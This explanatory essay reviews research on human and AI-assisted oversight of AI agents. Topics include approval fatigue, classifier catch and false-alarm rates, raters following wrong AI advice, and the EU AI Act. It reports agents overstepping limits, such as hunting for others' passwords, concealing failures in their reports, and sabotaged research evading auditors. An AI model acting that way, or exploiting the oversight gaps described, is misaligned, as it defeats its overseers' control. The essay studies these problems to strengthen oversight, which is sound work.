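Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue that researchers suspect in hospitals. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

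The study compares people with a classifier. No tester saw the classifier's verdict, so the study doesn't show whether the classifier's help would improve people's decisions. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer with files at stake may well read more carefully. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

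The 89% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms for this experiment, and software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. However, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An attentive developer should do better than the classifier on these cases, because developers know what they agreed to.

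People can recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. However, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to spot them. Some also did well by denying too many commands. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. People who choose to play such a game may know more about security than Anthropic's testers, but a difference this large suggests that the testers failed mostly because they didn't look at the commands, not because they didn't understand them.

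### Approval in everyday work

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. In March 2026, it had put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless because, as with overridden drug warnings, the approval rate hardly depends on whether anyone is following the rule. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a developer who caught every dangerous command would still approve 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for a developer who read none of them.

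Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users were probably working in isolated environments where an agent could do little damage. Others had evidently decided that the prompts weren't worth their time.

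Developers report similar behavior. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners who use agents and asked 107 of them about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents probably overstated their care, since few people like to admit that they approve things unread.

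Developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write don't seem to be more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reading the commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

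Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review agents' actions closely either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because developers who rely heavily on agents both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, in ways the adjustment didn't capture, rather than because hearing about problems makes people careless. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

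None of this measures actual harm. Anthropic tried to measure it in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

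Users in this comparison weren't randomly assigned a mode. They chose their own, and those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The percentages also describe flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, despite auto mode's much lower share among flagged sessions. The result is consistent with the experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that the classifier prevents more harm than people do.

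### Checking the code an agent has written

A developer has only seconds to spend on each command but can take longer over finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether the extra time helps. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read, test and change it before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

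Programmers readily noticed the visible failures, since they could not hand in the code until it passed. But they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average is a poor guide to how often programmers would catch other defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

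Most of them had done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should come to zero. The 43 failures break down as follows:

- in 6, the programmer relied on the required checks alone
- in 23, the programmer added only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code
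- in 5, the programmer tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there
- in 5, the programmer produced evidence of the defect but misread it
- in 4, the programmer recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it

The medical students with prescribing software often missed errors because they stopped looking things up. These programmers mostly did check, but their checks could not have exposed the defect. A company that measures how many tests its developers run, or how long they spend on review, could overestimate how many defects they catch. Time was still informative, since programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

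Feedback may have helped the programmers fix silent defects. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of these defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

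Nobody wrote the code without the agent, so the experiment has no unaided baseline to set these failures against.

### A reviewer who gets tired

If people approve carelessly because they get too many requests, sending them fewer could make the whole system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It lets actions with low scores run and sends the rest to a reviewer, who tires as requests accumulate. After n requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

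R(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K)),

where K is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests and then gets two percentage points worse with each one. After 65 requests the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five, and stays at that level.

Turan applied this to 125 actions. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to send 64% of the actions to the reviewer:

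| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64% | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

If the software sends every action for approval, the reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous ones among roughly the last 60. Letting some actions run without review saves the reviewer's attention, but some of those actions will be dangerous. The best policy balances the dangerous actions the reviewer misses against those the software doesn't send, so it depends on how well the software distinguishes safe actions from dangerous ones.

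No people took part in the simulation. Language models playing three types of reviewer, such as a cautious one and a pragmatic one, labelled how risky the actions were, to show how much reviewers might disagree. Turan's own labels determined which actions counted as dangerous, and the formula simulated the reviewer who gets tired. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation shows that more human review can make a system less safe, but a company can't use it to work out how many prompts are too many.

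Anthropic's testers refused less often as prompts accumulated, which is the direction Turan's model predicts. But the reviewer in the model starts out perfect, while the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If that is how well a fresh reviewer does, preventing fatigue would still leave more than four fifths of dangerous commands approved. Most of the problem must have other causes, perhaps that people rarely see a dangerous command or that the prompt gives them little information.

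In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) varied the number of approval requests. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group decided on only ten, because a model approved eight safe ones for them. They blocked 53.9%, so having fewer requests did not make them more careful. However, 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

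### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they must be reading at least some of the plans closely. This doesn't prove that people would catch more danger in a plan than in individual requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike its approach, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment never saw a plan with a dangerous step in it.

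One likely reason is that plans are easier to understand. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. That is the least informative format in use, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it also approves everything inside the script. To judge it properly, a developer would have to read the script, and then do the same for the next command.

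Reading a plan also benefits the developer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they put a lot of work into plans but rarely watched the agent carry them out. Correcting a plan saves them from redoing the code later, while refusing a command usually just delays the work to prevent an accident that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

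Plans also show the problems that developers care about most. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. So developers may be reading plans mainly to get the software they want, and any gain in safety may be a side effect.

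Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, although some also described agents that departed from theirs. The dangerous actions in Anthropic's incident log were largely improvised. For example, an agent that can't log in might start searching for other people's passwords, which its plan would not have mentioned.

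This suggests asking for approval of the plan at the start, letting routine steps run, and asking again when the agent departs from the plan or is about to do something it can't undo. Many developers want similar checks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when its instructions were ambiguous. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a model that chooses when to pause for confirmation during a task. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.5% faster with it. The study measured time and preference, but not whether people caught anything dangerous.

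The later requests should describe effects rather than commands. "Delete 4,000 files, 300 of which have no backup" gives a developer a reason to object. If nobody should ever allow a certain command, the software can block it outright. Anthropic's auto mode already blocks sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do so has to leave the mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

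Letting users set the rules beforehand did not appear to help in Yan's experiment. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still depended on how they answered once the agent was at work. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about and blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

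A company cannot tell from approval rates whether moving its approval points worked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in agents' work to see whether overseers catch them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be harmless, since only the text of the prompt has to change. By the standard sample-size formula, about 100 planted prompts under each design, old and new, would be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 14% to 30%. The company would have to spread them over many developers, because people who expect a test read more carefully than usual.

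## AI help for people who oversee AI

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. It seems natural to show developers what such a classifier has found, so that they can combine it with their own knowledge of the task. This is AI-assisted oversight, in which people use one AI to help them check the work of another. It is decision support for reviewers, and it can fail in the same ways as decision support for doctors and judges.

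### Flags, verdicts and evidence

Suppose again that an agent asks a developer for permission to delete a folder of what look like temporary files. A second AI could help the developer by flagging the request, giving a verdict with an explanation, or collecting evidence that the developer can check.

| Form of help | What the developer sees | Expected omission errors | Expected commission errors |
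|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A red mark beside the command | More when no mark appears, because the developer checks less | Some, when the developer refuses a safe command after a false alarm |
| Verdict with explanation | "Unsafe: this folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices" | More when the explanation leaves out a problem | Many, because a good explanation can make a wrong verdict convincing |
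| Evidence | A list of the files, when someone last used them and whether backups exist | Few, if the list covers the problem | Few, because there is no answer to copy |

Evidence takes the most time to use. It can also mislead, since software selects what to include and the developer still has to interpret it. Some programmers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

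The early experiments used critiques, in which a model describes the flaws in another model's work, and which are closest to a verdict with an explanation. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code written by a model (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The critic models also reported problems that did not exist. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues add in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that the 2024 critic outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. There is little reason to keep a reviewer who only matches the AI, so the case for keeping one depends on how often people correct the AI when it is wrong.

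### Which kinds of help led raters astray

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and trained fact-checkers established which were accurate. An AI checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for paid raters recruited online and working on their own.

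The checker was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of the unaided raters was right on 71.3%. A company would want to send these cases to a person, so the researchers concentrated on them. They divided a new set of raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

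| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations from websites | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the checker's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

The reasoning and verdict raised the chance of following good advice (r in the first section) from 71% to 86%, and the chance of following bad advice (w) from about 38% to 55%. Evidence raised r by less and left w roughly unchanged. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters do worse when the checker was wrong. A verdict on its own may have done so too, but that difference could be due to chance. The screen warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading, but this evidently did not protect them.

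The best form of help depends on how accurate the AI is. If raters kept behaving as they did in the table, the reasoning and verdict would work better than evidence once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the checker was more confident, but the checker alone did better there than raters with any kind of help. Evidence worked best in the cases where raters could improve on the checker's judgment.

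The most accurate system used the checker's verdict when the checker was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of raters with evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the raters without help and 87.7% for the checker alone. The 91.3% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy a little, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences and many of the raters with evidence may have had practice from earlier rounds.

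Practice changed the results. In a later round, unaided raters got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters significantly worse than no help. A company that tests its review tools on new staff could therefore choose one that makes experienced staff less accurate.

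### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

Studies of other tasks have since found a similar imbalance. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 lay raters to answer questions on general knowledge, long documents, deception and other topics. On 122 questions where the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was low, the raters' majority vote was right 28.4% of the time without help. When raters saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, this rose to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own accuracy (37.7%). Accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5 points, which could have been due to chance, on those it had answered incorrectly.

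Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest parts to the rater. This helped with some factual questions but not with deception. The model would split a conversation into questions about its surface topic, such as gardening, with none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This directed raters' attention elsewhere and made the deception hard for them to catch.

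*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real oversight, such as recognising deceptive answers and unsafe plans by agents. The 416 raters judged 3,957 items, and each item received at least three ratings. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw either three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model or a version of the task that Google's Gemini had divided into steps and mostly filled in.

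| | Three possible answers | Steps filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on all items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, because raters did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. An organisation that tracked only the average would have missed that its reviewers made about two fifths fewer useful corrections. Raters recognised 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the steps.

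Hiding the AI's preference did not prevent this. Raters saw the three answers in random order, without knowing which one the model favoured. When the favourite was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. The model may have written a better explanation for its favourite, or the raters may have independently preferred the same answer.

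These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the differences. They also used answers the AI gave separately to judge whether it was "wrong", and those answers did not always match the advice a rater saw. But the pattern agrees with the experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which each group of raters worked under a single condition.

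Setting two opposing arguments side by side might keep people from relying on either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. This compares the same judges before and after, so it doesn't show that a debate helps more than the evidence alone. Jain and colleagues' raters saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", and got 64.9% right, no better than the unaided group. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help.

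Clearer records of an agent's work have had mixed results too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With samples this small, the effect sizes are uncertain.

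In the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the "reasonable" process the agent had followed. One participant read in the agent's own log that it had added three items to an online order and believed it, though the browser showed only two. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes testing whether monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention, and whether they can point to evidence the user can check.

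### Flags for rare dangers

Errors were common in all of these experiments, but most of what an agent does at work is harmless. This changes what a flag means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a flag catches 89% of dangerous actions and goes off for 1% of safe ones. For 100,000 actions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 89 | 11 | 100 |
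| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,088 | 98,912 | 100,000 |

Only 89 of the 1,088 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The software wrongly flags 1% of safe actions, but there are so many safe actions that the false alarms far outnumber the correct flags. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this reasoning to courts, where tools label some defendants as at high risk of violence. It notes that the major studies of such tools rarely report what share of these labels are correct.

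The flag is still very useful. Of the actions it marks, 1 in 12 is dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all actions. At two minutes per action, a reviewer could check the flagged actions in about 36 hours, while checking all 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours.

Reviewing mostly false flags can make people less attentive. About eleven of every twelve flags are false, so a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 92% of the time. Doctors who see mostly irrelevant warnings dismiss some important ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a similar tendency in people who search images for rare things, such as abnormal blood cells. The rarer the target, the more often they answer "no" and the more they miss.

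If our reviewer stopped 60% of the 89 dangerous actions that the software flagged, they would catch 53 of the 100. Software that blocked everything it flagged would catch all 89, but it would also block 999 safe actions. The reviewer has to tell the dangerous actions from the safe ones, and a flag alone doesn't help with that. It would make sense to use flags to choose which actions a person reviews, and then to give that person evidence about those actions.

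The other 11 dangerous actions are hidden among nearly 99,000 that the software let through, about one in 9,000. No one will find them by reading, and people check less when a support system gives no warning. Protection against them has to come from other measures, such as backups and limits on what the agent can reach.

A lower false-alarm rate would help the reviewer more than a higher catch rate. If the flag caught every dangerous action, the share of flags that are real would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it instead went off for 0.4% of safe actions, the rate Anthropic reported for its classifier in an earlier test, the share would be 18%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09%.

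Giving AI reviewers more to read can make false alarms more common. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI reviewers judged work of which half was flawed. With a detailed record of how someone had done the work, they missed no flawed items, compared with 1.4% without the record. But they wrongly objected to 60% of the sound items, up from 39%. By the paper's calculation, the record is worth using only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. If only one item in 1,000 were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as bad. A missed error could do that much harm if an agent can delete a company's only customer database, but not if it renames files.

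### Carrying over findings from other fields

Like doctors who get drug warnings, people who oversee AI see many cases, few of which involve a serious violation, and are usually free to ignore the advice. They are therefore likely to dismiss flags too readily and to check less when there is no flag. Experiments with raters show directly that they also follow wrong advice. The evidence for fatigue is less direct, because those experiments did not reproduce long stretches of harmless cases. It comes mostly from hospitals, and also from the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

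The findings from the courts and from war apply more narrowly. Professionals in the European Commission's experiment failed to correct discriminatory advice, partly because discrimination is rarely visible in a single application. An AI could help by collecting similar cases for comparison, which few reviewers have time to do. The casualty records are a reason to watch the total number of errors as well as the error rate. If a display makes review faster but no more accurate, a company might run more agents with the same reviewers, and more errors would get through.

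Oversight of AI also differs from these fields in that the assistant may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks, which could make the results worse. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text, whereas a hospital's list of drug interactions can be out of date, but there is no reason to expect it to be wrong about the same drugs as the doctor. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Gemini overlapped more (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean identical errors) than those of a model and unaided people (0.41). If the better of two answers were always chosen, a person and a model together could have reached 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two models.

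Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies. A model that checks a closely related model might share even more of its errors, and in the fact-checking experiment the checker and the chatbot were both versions of Gemini. The lower overlap between human and AI errors is a good reason to keep people involved, but it applies to people who judge for themselves. Raters who had AI help made errors more like the AI's.

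The AI under review may also make unusually persuasive errors. A missing entry doesn't make a drug list look more trustworthy, but developers train language models partly on people's ratings, and Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable ratings can reward answers that look good without being good. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and they note that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. The rates at which doctors follow wrong advice may therefore understate how often errors would mislead people who oversee AI.

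Overseeing AI is likely to get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes research on four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors with AI help did not do significantly better than chance at telling deliberately corrupted research from honest work. The study had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the help made any difference.

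The rules for people who oversee AI are often vague. A drug label lists which drugs doctors must not combine, but "don't approve risky actions" leaves the reviewer to decide what is risky. In Turan's simulation, the cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three simulated reviewers was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Real people might agree more or less.

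Medicine is not so different here, since the experts who reviewed emergency doctors' responses in Seoul scored only 0.28 on a similar scale. An AI's verdict has more influence when the rule is vague, because a reviewer who accepts the verdict also accepts the AI's reading of the rule, and there may be no later test result to show that the reading was wrong. Experiments with planted errors don't capture this well, because researchers plant errors that everyone would recognise as errors.

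### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some applications in courts and medicine. The Act exempts military systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

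Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Critics object that the law requires abilities people may not have. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do, but give little indication of whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar argument about volume. If reviewers or their employers take the blame for errors while others can easily produce more material, review becomes a formality once there is consistently more material than reviewers can handle. The paper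 cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. The number of people available to review their work presumably did not grow as fast.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias looks especially weak. The medical students, the AI-trained physicians and the fact-checking raters all knew the machine could be wrong, yet they followed many of its errors.

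A defender of Article 14 can reply that it is mainly a duty on the company that designs the system. If ordinary reviewers can't catch the system's errors at a normal workload, they can't oversee it effectively and the company has not complied. On this reading, the evidence about human limits is a reason to enforce the article strictly. Its critics don't necessarily want less oversight either. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to build in pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep them in practice.

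The reply is convincing only if someone measures what share of errors reviewers can catch, and Article 14 sets no minimum. A regulator could ask for results from a test with realistically few planted errors, run at a realistic pace, both with and without the AI help. Showing that reviewers have an override button would not be enough, since the raters in these experiments were always free to disagree with the AI.
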